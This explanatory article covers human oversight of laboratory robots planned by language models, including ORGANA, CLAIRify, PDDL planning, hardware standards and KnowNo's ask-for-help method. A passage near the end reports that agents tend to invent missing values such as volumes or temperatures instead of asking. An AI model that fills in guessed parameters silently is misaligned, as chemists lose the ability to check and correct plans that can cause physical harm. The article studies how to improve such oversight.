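# Human oversight of laboratory robots planned by language models

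## What are LLM-planned laboratory robots, and where does a person come in?

In a self-driving laboratory (SDL), software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out. The equipment can be as ordinary as pumps, heaters, balances and a robot arm that moves glassware. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for laboratories where the software interprets each result and uses it to select the next experiment. A machine that fills plates from a fixed list is automated but not self-driving. According to the survey *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, people often confuse the two.

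A large language model (LLM) learns from text to write plans, code and questions in reply to instructions. In the laboratory, it mostly translates what chemists type or say into instructions for a robot. Chemists used to need a structured programming language, or a colleague who could encode the procedure by hand. An LLM agent is a program in which the LLM chooses an action, calls a tool or a device, and reads the result before it chooses again. Motion planners, device drivers and sensors, rather than the LLM, carry out the physical work. For this reason, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, credit an experimental result to the whole system unless someone has tested the parts separately.

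Some robots chose their own experiments well before LLMs (Adam, a yeast-genetics robot, did so in the 2000s), but researchers first combined such robots with LLMs in 2023. Coscientist used OpenAI's GPT-4 and internet search to plan experiments, and wrote code that a commercial cloud laboratory could run for a remote customer (Tobias and Wahab, 2025, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*). ChemCrow gave an LLM 18 tools, including literature search, calculators and IBM's RoboRXN synthesis platform, and made two known molecules. CLAIRify, a narrower University of Toronto program from the same year, translated written procedures into XDL, a structured, machine-executable language for chemistry, so that a robot arm could carry them out. The Toronto group then built ORGANA on CLAIRify. *Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an assistant that asks the chemist questions,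 plans a whole series of experiments and writes a report at the end.

A wrong sentence from an LLM wastes some of the reader's time, but a wrong command to laboratory equipment can do physical damage. A heater can ruin a sample, a pump can empty the right liquid into the wrong beaker, and a robot arm can break whatever it hits. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, list unintended robot motion, spills and damaged equipment among the consequences of laboratory faults, with risks to people nearby. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that physical consequences cannot always be reset. Errors that are hard to notice may be worse than obvious ones. If a little waste gets into the beaker used for measurements, nothing breaks and no motor stalls, but every later reading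 from that beaker is suspect.

### One request, from words to data

A Pourbaix diagram shows how a compound's redox potential changes with pH. The redox potential is roughly the voltage at which the compound takes up or gives off electrons, and pH measures how acidic the solution is. Darvish and colleagues had ORGANA make a Pourbaix diagram for a quinone, one of a family of molecules that chemists are investigating for flow batteries. Making the diagram by hand is tedious, partly because someone has to polish the electrode.

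Work with ORGANA starts with a conversation. In one recorded example the chemist said, "I would like to generate a Pourbaix plot for an unknown quinone." The chemist then answers the system's questions, one at a time, about which instruments and solutions are on the bench, how to make a single measurement and why, what result to expect, and how many measurements to make. This chemist wanted six, at pH 4 to 9, and expected the potential to become more negative as the pH rose. A camera on the robot arm locates the glassware, and the chemist tells the system what each beaker is for. Linking a term in the plan, such as "waste beaker", to a particular object in the laboratory is called grounding.

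The LLM now writes a procedure for the first solution. It specifies how many millilitres of buffer, salt solution, water and quinone to mix, followed by a pH reading, a voltage scan and disposal. Planning software turns this into 19 actions for the arm, the pump and the instruments. The pump mixes the solution. The arm holds the electrode against a polishing pad for 30 seconds, because its surface degrades from one measurement to the next, and rinses it for another 30. A potentiostat, which applies a voltage and records the current, sweeps between −1.5 and 0.5 volts three times, and software takes the midpoint of the two current peaks as the redox potential. The pump then moves the liquid to another beaker, where a probe reads the pH. The LLM compares the results with what the chemist expected and proposes the next solution. Six solutions take 114 actions, and because many of these depend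 on earlier ones, an early error can spoil everything after it.

The output is a short table of numbers and a fitted line. In one run, the potential fell from −0.388 volts at pH 3.87 to −0.674 volts at pH 9.13. In theory, the line drops by 59 millivolts per pH unit, bends at a pH characteristic of the molecule, continues half as steeply, then bends again and goes flat. The chemist wanted to find the slope and the position of the first bend.

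### Four points of human contact

A design has a human in the loop when a person must answer, approve or intervene at set points in the work. The quinone request has four such points, though a system can omit some of them, as ORGANA does.

A clarification is a question that the system asks before the robot moves, because an instruction has more than one reasonable reading. For example, two similar beakers may be on the bench, and only the chemist knows which one is for waste. At this stage, the chemist can correct a misunderstanding with one sentence.

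A confirmation is a person's approval of a stated plan or action before the machines carry it out. In a normal run, ORGANA does not ask for one, so the chemist never approves the 19 actions. After the chemist's last answer, it announces that it will start and will get in touch if it has questions. A mistake in the chemist's description, such as a volume ten times too large, could therefore reach the pump. In one mode of the group's user study, the system did wait for the chemist before each experiment.

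During the run, the person answers alerts. ORGANA sends one when the LLM judges that the measurements do not match what the chemist said to expect. Darvish and colleagues give an example in which the potential rose from −0.681 to −0.492 volts between pH 4.83 and pH 5.96, when it should have fallen. The chemist can reply that the pump was stuck, ask for a repeat, or tell the system to carry on. The system can also send an alert when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or fail to send one when something is (a missed error). In other systems, the person may respond by taking control of the robot. Wu and colleagues study teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, for mishaps such as a vial that the gripper has dropped.

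Last, a person reads the report, and the sample that the Toronto group published shows why careful reading matters. Its opening summary gives the range of the experiments as pH 7 to pH 9, but the data in the same paragraph start at pH 3.87. The log's fourth entry describes pH 7 as the start of the series, as if the run had restarted there, and the mistake seems to have carried over into the summary. The same entry records that the system called a person, whose entire feedback was "go". The reading that prompted the call fits the trend, so the call may have been a false alarm.

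The fitted values can mislead in a subtler way. The report puts the second bend of the line at pH 12.380, to three decimal places, though the robot measured nothing above pH 9.13 and the literature value is 10.92. The report includes plots of the uncertainty, and an electrochemist would probably discount the number at once, but a reader in a hurry might copy it into a table.

### Five levels of autonomy

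How much of this falls to a person depends on how much the laboratory does alone. Tobias and Wahab set out five levels, which researchers adapted from the car industry's scale for driving automation. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the investigator to the driver and the laboratory equipment to the vehicle. The table also draws on *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry*, which uses the same five levels and is more explicit about how much of the work people do at the lower ones.

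| Level | What the machines do | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Single tasks, such as dispensing liquids or running calculations | Most of the work |
| 2. Partial | Several steps in a row, or one intellectual task such as drafting a protocol | Sets up the equipment and supervises it |
| 3. Conditional | At least one full cycle of experiment and interpretation | Supplies the hypothesis and deals with anomalies |
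| 4. High | Writes protocols, runs them, analyses the data and revises the hypothesis | Provides the initial hypotheses, goals and plans |
| 5. Full | The whole scientific method, over many cycles | Sets high-level goals, maintains and restocks the machines, receives the results |

Level 3 is the minimum for a self-driving laboratory. Nobody had reached level 5 when Tobias and Wahab wrote, and the most advanced platforms Wu and colleagues name a year later are at level 4. The grading is loose. For example, Tobias and Wahab place the Mobile Robot Chemist, which carries samples around a laboratory built for people, at level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives a mobile robotic chemist as its example of level 4.

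ORGANA is probably closest to level 3, since it runs on its own until a result looks wrong. But people set out the glassware and mixed the buffers to the right pH by hand, and a single level doesn't show that work. Tobias and Wahab prefer to grade hardware and software separately. The software grade depends partly on who sets the range of the search and who picks each experiment within it. In ORGANA's case, the chemist set the range and the LLM picked the next solution, although it had little choice because there were only six whole-number pH values to test.

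At level 3, a person who steps in "only for anomalies" depends on the system to recognise them, so if it misses an error, nobody sees the error until the report, and perhaps not even then. A higher level means that people have less to do, but not necessarily that the laboratory is safer or its results better. Zhu and Cai object to a single scale of autonomy for a similar reason. They argue that an automated laboratory restricted to a list of permitted procedures, with interlocks that block dangerous actions, may deserve more trust than a software agent with free use of a network and its passwords.

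### Executable, correct, harmless

Claims that such a system "works" can refer to three different things, and a run can succeed at one while failing at another.

One question is whether the machines can execute the plan. This means that the procedure is valid XDL, the arm can reach the beaker, and the equipment and materials are in the state each action requires. This is the easiest to test, but it doesn't show whether the chemistry is right, because an otherwise valid procedure with the wrong concentration will still run.

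Even when a plan runs successfully, its result has to be compared with a source outside the system to check that it is scientifically right. ORGANA also measured how much salt, sugar and alum dissolve in water. The plans ran, but the results differed from the literature by 7.2, 11.2 and 12.3 percent, mainly because the robot poured imprecisely. The quinone results were more accurate, with three complete experiments giving slopes of −61.3, −61.8 and −61.0 millivolts per pH unit, against the theoretical −59. The first bend was further off, at pH 8.03 for the combined data against a published 7.68. Human chemists using the same potentiostat and pH sensor got 8.02, which suggests that the discrepancy comes from the method or the instruments and not from the robot.

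Another concern is harm, such as injury, spills, broken equipment, or perhaps a ruined batch of something expensive. Avoiding harm can reduce accuracy. Darvish and colleagues took no measurements above pH 9 because they did not want corrosive, more alkaline solutions in a robotics laboratory, and the missing points made the position of the first bend less certain. Harm is also the hardest of the three to measure, because serious accidents should be rare. Zhu and Cai list rare hazards and long unattended operation among the things that controlled physical experiments typically fail to reveal. Three quinone experiments without an accident could come from a very safe system or from one that breaks something once every fifty runs.

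## How does a chemist's request become a plan for several machines?

Three programs work on the request after the chemist's last answer and before the arm first moves. An LLM proposes the next experiment in ordinary English. CLAIRify, which contains a second LLM, rewrites the proposal in XDL. A planner without a language model then works out which machine does each task, the order of the tasks, and how the arm has to move. CLAIRify and the planner both check their output before passing it on, but neither checks the chemistry.

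### Choosing the next experiment

ORGANA uses the ReAct prompting scheme, in which the LLM works from a running record of thoughts, actions and observations. In ORGANA, an action is a whole experimental procedure rather than a single robot movement. The thought is the reason for the experiment, and the observation is what the instruments measured. The first thought and action come from the chemist's answers in the opening conversation.

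For each later experiment, the prompt contains the chemist's goal, the equipment and solutions on the bench, the chemist's worked example, the record so far, and any human comments. The LLM must return a procedure, a reason for it, and a prediction. For instance, after the first reading in the quinone series, the LLM described a pH of 3.87 as slightly low but acceptable, proposed the same recipe with the pH 5 buffer, and predicted a more negative potential.

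The record stops the LLM from proposing the same experiment twice. To keep the prompt short, ORGANA has the LLM condense every three experiments into a summary. The fourth experiment would therefore be the first that the LLM planned from a summary, which may explain why the published log seems to start again at its fourth entry. But Darvish and colleagues don't discuss the entry, and someone may have restarted the program instead.

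Before the run, the LLM has to classify the request as a Pourbaix diagram, a titration, a solubility test or a recrystallisation, because the type of experiment determines how the software processes the results. If the request fits none of these, the program exits.

### From English to valid XDL

An XDL file lists the hardware and reagents and then gives the steps in order. This step adds water to a vessel:

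`<Add vessel="V1" reagent="Water" amount="200 ml"/>`

`Add` is the action, and the vessel, reagent and amount are its properties. A chemist can read the line without training, but a machine will reject it if a required property is missing or has the wrong name.

The internet contains very little XDL, so LLMs had little to learn from. In *Errors are Useful Prompts*, Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to convert ten procedures to XDL without describing the language to it. The model failed on all ten, mostly just rephrasing the procedure. The group therefore added a description of XDL to the prompt, including the permitted actions and the properties each accepts. The output still contained errors, so they added a verifier, an ordinary program that checks the output against fixed rules.

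The verifier first checks that the text is well-formed XML, the general markup format on which XDL is based. It then checks that each action exists, has its mandatory properties and uses any optional ones correctly. It also looks for vessels and reagents that the plan uses without declaring them. If the user has supplied a list of the available equipment, anything the plan uses that is not on the list counts as an error. CLAIRify sends the errors back to the LLM with the faulty plan and the original request, and the LLM tries again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no errors. If errors remain after ten rounds, the loop stops and the user gets an error message instead of a plan.

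The LLM corrects faulty plans much more reliably when it receives detailed feedback on its mistakes. Skreta and colleagues tested this on ten validation procedures. When they returned the faulty plan with only a remark that it was incorrect, the LLM repaired none of them. Without the plan, it succeeded on 30 percent when given the latest list of errors and 50 percent when given the errors from all previous rounds. It succeeded on all ten when given both the faulty plan and its latest errors. The sample is tiny, but the gap between none and all is unlikely to be due to chance.

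The group then ran CLAIRify on 108 published procedures for making organic compounds. It produced valid plans for 105, after an average of 2.6 passes through the verifier. SynthReader, an older program that matches text against hand-written patterns, produced valid plans for 92. On 40 simple instructions for kitchen chemistry, CLAIRify produced a plan for all 40 and SynthReader for none. Missing properties made up almost half of the 642 errors the verifier caught in the organic procedures. In the kitchen set, for which the group had supplied an equipment list, the LLM's most common mistake was to use something that was not declared in the plan or that the robot did not have.

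Some valid plans were bad chemistry. Experimental chemists who compared the two programs' plans preferred CLAIRify's in 75 of 108 cases and SynthReader's in 13, apparently because SynthReader tended to omit steps. But CLAIRify's plans contained more wrong actions. Some reused a vessel without washing it. One procedure called for drying a solution over magnesium sulphate, which here meant passing it through a short cartridge, but CLAIRify wrote a generic drying step. Other plans set a heater's temperature to "boiling point", which a chemist would understand but a heater can't use.

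One of the plans that the paper presents as a success contains a worse mistake. The procedure starts with a solution of m-CPBA, a strong oxidant, at 0 °C, to which the chemist adds a second solution drop by drop. SynthReader reduced this to one step that added a volume of zero. CLAIRify's plan prepares the two solutions in separate vessels and then combines them, but it chills the second vessel while that vessel is still empty and leaves the oxidant at room temperature. It also doesn't specify that the second solution should be added slowly. Both errors matter because chemists usually cool a mixture and add a reagent dropwise to control the heat of a reaction. Every line of the plan is valid XDL, and the verifier has no rule about which solution should be cold.

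Skreta and colleagues propose adding some chemical knowledge to the verifier, such as tables of boiling points and a rule against reusing unwashed vessels. That would probably help, but each new rule catches only the kind of mistake someone anticipated.

### Preconditions and effects

XDL leaves out most details of the physical work. For example, a step that transfers liquid to the waste beaker doesn't specify where the beaker is or whether the arm is already holding something. ORGANA turns the XDL steps into goals for a task and motion planning program, which computes the order of actions and the robot movements that carry them out.

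The planner works from a description in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation from the 1990s. Programmers describe the laboratory in statements that are either true or false, such as "beaker 1 is on the table" or "the robot is free". They then define each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and its effects, the statements it makes true or false.

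Darvish and colleagues illustrate this with a dirty beaker. The preconditions of the action *wash* are that the beaker is at the washing station and isn't already clean, and its effect is that the beaker counts as washed. If the goal is a washed beaker but the beaker is on the table, the robot can't wash it yet. *Place* would put it at the station, but only if the robot is holding it. *Pick* makes the robot hold it, and requires only that the robot is free and that the description includes the beaker and its location, which are both true here. The plan is therefore *pick*, *place*, *wash*. Nobody had to write that sequence in advance, and if the beaker had started at the washing station, the plan would have been *wash* alone.

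The planner can use the same reasoning to send an electrode to the washing station. If a voltage scan requires a rinsed electrode, and the electrode is still dirty from polishing, the planner has to insert a rinse before the scan. The arm has to be holding the electrode before moving to the station, and after the rinse the planner treats the electrode as clean.

A sequence can make logical sense and still be physically impossible, for example because a flask blocks the arm's path. ORGANA therefore uses PDDLStream, which adds small programs ("streams") that generate candidate values, such as positions and paths, and certify that they satisfy the required relations. To avoid wasting time on movements that no plan needs, the planner assumes at first that a suitable value exists for most streams, finds a promising sequence, and only then checks the values that this sequence depends on. If a check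 fails, it keeps searching. In the solubility and recrystallisation experiments, the group also required the arm to keep vessels upright to prevent spills.

In the resulting plan, every action's preconditions hold when it starts, provided the description is right. Descriptions are easy to get wrong, because PDDL treats any statement missing from the starting description as false. If the description omits the fact that a beaker is on the table, the planner treats it as not there. The washing example also has no action that makes a beaker dirty again, so a washed beaker stays "washed" whatever anyone pours into it. This is harmless in a teaching example of three actions, but in a full description of a laboratory it would allow a formally correct plan to use a contaminated beaker.

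The planner would not correct the m-CPBA procedure either. It searches for an efficient way to reach whatever goals it receives, even if one of them is an empty vessel at 0 °C.

### Letting the machines overlap

Actions in basic PDDL take no time and happen one after another, so on a real bench the pump stands idle while the arm polishes the electrode. To let machines work at the same time, Darvish and colleagues split each action into a start and an end, following a later version of the language, PDDL 2.1.

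An action can start only if the device is free. When it starts, the planner marks the device as busy and records the starting time. When it ends, the planner frees the device and, if necessary, moves its clock forward to the time at which the action finishes. In between, the planner can start actions on other devices but not on this one, so two parts of a plan cannot use the same arm at the same time. Some actions occupy several devices. To polish the electrode, for instance, the arm has to hold it on the polishing pad while the pad moves.

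Using a free device can still interfere with another device's work. About 500 seconds into one run that the paper charts, the pump was due to move the solution to the pH beaker, but it had to wait because the potentiostat was still measuring that solution. A description that tracked only which devices were busy would have let the pump remove the solution in the middle of the scan.

Many schedules can satisfy all these conditions, so the planner needs a way to compare them. It looks for one with a low total cost:

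$$\text{total cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (t_i + D_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of actions in the plan, *tᵢ* is the time at which action *i* starts, and *Dᵢ* is how long it lasts. Action *i* finishes at *tᵢ* + *Dᵢ*, so the total cost is the sum of the finishing times. Suppose polishing takes one unit of time and mixing takes two. If the machines polish first and mix afterwards, the actions finish at times 1 and 3, and the cost is 4. If they start both at once, the actions finish at times 1 and 2, and the cost is 3.

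Minimising this sum doesn't always make the whole run as short as possible, because a schedule that finishes many short actions early can have a lower sum even if its last action ends later. This probably matters little in the quinone experiment, since so many steps have to wait for an earlier one.

The planner also works with rough durations. An action of up to a minute counts as one unit, up to two minutes as two, and more than three minutes as three. (The paper doesn't explain what happens between two and three minutes.) Finer distinctions would make the number of situations the planner has to consider grow too fast. ORGANA's execution software then runs the finished plan in several threads, so one device can receive its command while another is still working.

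The 19 actions for each buffer solution took an average of 21.67 minutes when run one at a time and 17.10 minutes when some overlapped, a reduction of 21.1 percent. However, over 12 trials, the planner needed an average of about 62 seconds to produce the sequential plan and 186 seconds to produce the parallel one. The parallel planning time also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for sequential planning.

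Overlap thus saves about four and a half minutes at the bench but adds about two minutes of planning. Over a whole diagram, the net saving is about 15 minutes if ORGANA plans afresh for each of the six solutions, or about 25 if it plans once and reuses the result. Reuse seems feasible, because Darvish and colleagues report that the plan stays the same from one solution to the next even when the XDL text varies slightly.

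The run in the paper's chart was a little slower than average, taking 22.43 minutes in sequence and 17.85 minutes in parallel. Each time comes from a single test of one solution, so the averages are a better guide to how much time overlap saves.

### Two limits of the planner

Somebody has to write the PDDL description, and Darvish and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for chemists who are not experts in planning and robotics. A chemist can change the pH range in one sentence, but adding a centrifuge would mean defining what it does, what has to be true before it starts, and which other devices it can interfere with. Chemists can therefore make plain-English requests only for equipment that a specialist has already modelled.

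ORGANA also can't revise its plan while the 19 actions are under way. If someone moves a beaker halfway through, the remaining steps presumably still rely on its old position. Between solutions, however, the LLM can change the next experiment in light of the last one.

### Instruments as callable skills

Some newer designs instead give an LLM agent direct access to the instruments. Each instrument or robot skill becomes a function, with a name, inputs and a description, that the agent can call. Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, had already popularised a standard of this kind for software, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT connect to Gmail or Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots*. Roboticists have started to use MCP for physical skills.

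*TARMAC* (Huang, Pipe and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of XDL. XDL doesn't specify whether a syringe pump, a pipetting robot or a robot arm with a flask should perform an `Add` step. This makes procedures portable, but engineers have to reprogram a general-purpose robot for each new one. The group, at the University of York, wanted a vocabulary of reusable movements. Roboticists and chemists went through 91 videos (273 minutes) from the university's teaching laboratories and marked 563 separate actions. They then merged the duplicates and sorted the rest.

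They sorted the actions by what a robot needs in order to control them. Some actions require attention to force. For example, a person inserting a stopper has to keep pushing after it stops moving, or it won't seal, so a robot can't use a camera alone to determine when to finish. Stirring has to repeat until the solution is uniform, whereas a robot can pour in one continuous motion. Pouring is also indirect, because the arm moves the liquid only by moving the flask. Programmers can turn the resulting basic actions into robot skills, combine these into longer routines, and offer them to an LLM through MCP.

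TARMAC, a proof of concept, can make the phrase "insert the stopper" precise enough for a robot. But it doesn't tell the agent which flask needs a stopper, so it doesn't fill the gap that CLAIRify's verifier leaves.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus. MHS gives each device a standard driver, the software that connects it to a computer. The driver accepts simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or to set one. Users can also describe the device in plain language, including facts that are usually found only in a paper manual or not written down at all, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce.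 For example, the maker of a heavy arm could restrict its speed and angles. An agent can then operate the device through MCP, typed commands or program code.

This is much less work for the person setting up the laboratory than writing a PDDL description. Anthropic claims it cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers in eight hours.

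An MHS agent can also change course during a run, which ORGANA's planner can't do. If the work is too long or too fast for the agent to work through every step, it can write a script for the machines to run on their own. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the result with a camera, tried again, and eventually wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra, a quantum-computing company, used agents to improve a procedure that brings a laser back to its exact frequency. Digital Trends reports that the old script took 150 seconds and succeeded 58 percent of the time, while the new one took six seconds and succeeded in 99.3 percent of 700 blind trials. Lasers are well suited to trial and error because a failed attempt takes only a few seconds, whereas a failed attempt with a scarce sample may use it up.

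The freedom to choose each step also has a drawback, because an agent that decides as it goes has no complete plan to check beforehand. ORGANA's planner, by contrast, establishes that the conditions in its description hold for all 19 actions before anything moves. Nor would the limits in an MHS driver fill this gap, since each applies to only one device. A maximum flow rate would not stop the pump from draining the beaker during a voltage scan, because the pump could do so without exceeding the limit. Users can program coordination between devices themselves, as a doctoral student at the University of Washington did so that a robot arm and a liquid handler could exchange plates without colliding. But then someone has to foresee the conflict, as whoever writes a PDDL description must.

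The early safety evidence is encouraging but limited. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, MHS blocked six deliberately introduced faults before any hardware moved. At the biotechnology company Genentech, bubbles disrupted the handling of a protein sample, a problem that no driver limit covered. Claude kept retrying the same software command until the researchers explained that the fault was physical. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

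These results come from Anthropic and its partners, and access to the preview requires an application. Anthropic plans to make MHS open source but has given no date. According to Digital Trends, it has not announced a public schema (the formal definition of the standard) or said who will govern it. European manufacturers may need those details soon. The EU's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

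## How does the system find out what the chemist meant?

The planner works towards whatever goals it receives, so a misunderstood request leads to a sound plan for the wrong experiment. Chemists leave out many details when they describe a procedure, and a colleague fills them in from habit or by looking at the bench. An LLM can fill them in too, often correctly, but the plan doesn't show which details it guessed.

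### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap in a chemist's instructions is a missing quantity. In a dialogue that Darvish and colleagues scripted for their user study, the chemist tells ORGANA to add 1 mL of acetic acid to the quinone mixture but doesn't give the acid's concentration. The pH of the solution would differ by more than half a unit depending on whether the acid was vinegar or pure acetic acid.

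The same script mentions three beakers without naming any of them. Leaving a vessel unnamed is harmless if the instruction could refer to only one. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for testing robots, includes an instruction to fill "the food storage container" with honey when both a plastic and a glass one are available. The collection pairs each ambiguous task with a clear version, which in this case names the glass container.

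A change in the scene can make an instruction ambiguous even if the wording stays the same. *AgentChemist* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample instruction that refers to the beaker on the magnetic stirrer, which would become ambiguous if someone set up a second stirrer. *SG-CoT* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by letting the LLM query a graph of the objects around the robot and how they relate. The LLM can then identify which object is ambiguous and ask about it.

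Stopping rules are often missing as well. "Add water until the salt dissolves" doesn't specify how clear the liquid has to be. In ORGANA's solubility test, the robot judges cloudiness from the brightness of a camera image, so someone has to decide at what brightness the solid counts as dissolved. The instruction in *AgentChemist* gives an end point, pH 12.5, but no acceptable margin of error.

Finally, the equipment may be unable to do what the chemist wants. Suppose a chemist asks the system to locate both bends in the quinone's Pourbaix line. The second bend is at about pH 11, but ORGANA's buffers stop at pH 9, so asking the chemist which buffer to use would be useless. The system has to recognise that none of the buffers is suitable and tell the chemist.

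LLMs are not very good at identifying what is wrong with a laboratory protocol. *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that repairs faulty protocols, classified the fault correctly 66.9 percent of the time, two points better than the best LLM on its own. With a memory built from examples of faults, it reached 76.8 percent. Its repairs with that memory scored 55.5 out of 100 when two other LLMs judged them. A system that misidentifies the fault in nearly a quarter of cases will presumably ask some of its questions about the wrong problem.

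### ORGANA's fixed questions

ORGANA asks every user for the same information rather than trying to judge which requests are ambiguous. The opening prompt gives the LLM a form with six blanks: one for the experiment, three for a worked example, one for what is on the bench, and one for the number of experiments to run. After each reply, the LLM must report which blank the reply has filled, if any, and write the next question. When no blanks remain, it writes a marker that ends the conversation.

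The worked example is the most useful part of the form. In the recorded quinone request, the chemist specifies 2 mL of pH 4 buffer, 1 mL of salt solution, 5 mL of water and 2 mL of quinone. The LLM can reuse these volumes for the other five buffers, so the chemist only has to give them once. The example also includes an expected outcome. This chemist expected a pH of about 4 but said they did not know the first potential, which the form allowed.

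Darvish and colleagues list a "stopping criterion" among the things ORGANA asks about, but the blank in the prompt is only for a number of experiments. If the chemist has six buffers to test, "six" is a sufficient answer. For a titration, where the measurements determine when to stop, the stopping rule would have to come from the chemist's procedure or the robot's software.

The LLM checks that each blank has an answer, but the prompt has no instruction to check that the answer is complete. In the scripted dialogue, ORGANA moves on without asking about the strength of the acid. The form also provides no way to detect an answer that is clear but wrong. The compound is anthraquinone-1-sulfonate in the script, but the group's experiments used anthraquinone-2-sulfonate. This may be only a slip in the script, but ORGANA wouldn't question a real chemist who made the same mistake.

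The user study can't show how often such things happen, because the participants read their answers from the script during a few minutes of dialogue. It tested whether chemists could use the dialogue, but not whether the questions would remind them of something they had forgotten to mention.

After the form, ORGANA has to identify the vessels. Its detection software searches the camera image for a "glass object", which doesn't distinguish between two small beakers, so the system shows the chemist each vessel it has found and asks, "What will this be used for?" The chemist types or speaks an answer, and the LLM matches it to a list of official names, for example matching "main exp beaker" to the experiment beaker. The prompt doesn't give the LLM the option of answering that no name fits, so it could match an unexpected description to the wrong name.

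Mixing up the reaction and waste beakers can ruin a whole run. Suppose the chemist mistakenly labels the waste beaker as the reaction beaker, and it still holds liquid from an experiment on another compound. The pump adds the fresh quinone solution to the old liquid, which dilutes the quinone and may shift the pH. The scan then picks up both compounds. ORGANA takes the highest and lowest values in the scan as the quinone's peaks, so if the other compound gives a stronger signal, the software calculates the wrong potential. The pump then empties the mixture into the clean beaker, which leaves no clean vessel for the other five solutions. The planner would not detect the mistake, because it identifies the beakers only by their labels.

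### Leaving it to the LLM

Fixed questions can become tedious for someone who uses the same bench every day. Some newer systems let an LLM agent decide when to ask. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent for EOS, a program that coordinates laboratory instruments. At any point, the agent can ask up to ten questions, each with several suggested answers and a space for a different one. One of the agents in *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) also asks users to confirm unclear details. AgentChemist's planner, by contrast, turns the instruction and the camera view directly into a plan.

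In simulated laboratories, the EOS agent wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 97 percent of 65 trials. But in more than half of these trials, the request named the quantities to optimise and told the agent how to choose the beaker. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent handles vaguer requests.

Research on LLMs outside the laboratory suggests that they ask for clarification too rarely by default. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise ambiguity when asked about it directly, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given an ambiguous question. Background text made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This may be a problem for agents like the one in EOS, which start with a long description of the laboratory's devices and tasks, although answering questions is quite different from planning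 experiments.

A wrong guess matters more when the LLM can use tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which researchers removed information from requests and found that agents tended to invent the missing values instead of asking for them. In a laboratory, the invented value could be a volume or a temperature. *AgentAbstain*'s own test pairs each request that should make an agent hold back with a similar one it should carry out, so an agent can't do well by asking every time.

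### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a way to decide when a robot should ask. Their system, KnowNo, was designed for household tasks. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

The LLM first writes four different next steps. The program labels them A to D and adds option E, "an option not listed here". It then asks the LLM to choose one and uses the probability the LLM gives each letter as that option's score. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias, because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

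The scores can't be taken at face value, because an LLM may give 90 percent to answers that are right much less often. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. People label each of these calibration cases with the right answer, and the program calculates

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here *xᵢ* is the situation in case *i*, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and *f̂* is the LLM's score for that answer. A high *κ* means that the LLM gave the right answer a low score. The program sorts the *N* values of *κ* from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

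$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where *ε* is the error rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is *q̂*, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 1 − *q̂* in a new situation. If exactly one option survives, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks.

For example, a laboratory might use this rule to choose a beaker. It has collected 99 past instructions, each labelled with the beaker the chemist meant, and it accepts an error rate of 10 percent. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the program takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values. If that value is 0.75, the threshold is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the program keeps any beaker that scores at least 0.25. The table shows three possible instructions for a bench with two small beakers and a large one, leaving out option E for simplicity.

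| Instruction | Small beaker, left | Small beaker, right | Large beaker | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Empty it into the small beaker" | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | Two survive, and the system asks "left or right?" |
| "Empty it into the small beaker on the left" | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | One survives, and the pump starts |
| "Empty it into the beaker" | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | All three survive, and the system asks about all of them |

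The 90th value works because the new instruction is assumed to be the same kind of case as the old ones. If you rank its *κ* with the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right beaker scores at least 0.25 and is kept.

This argument holds even if the LLM is poor. Such a model gives right answers low scores during calibration, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the share of correct plans stayed about the same, but the share of trials that needed help rose from 67 to 86 percent.

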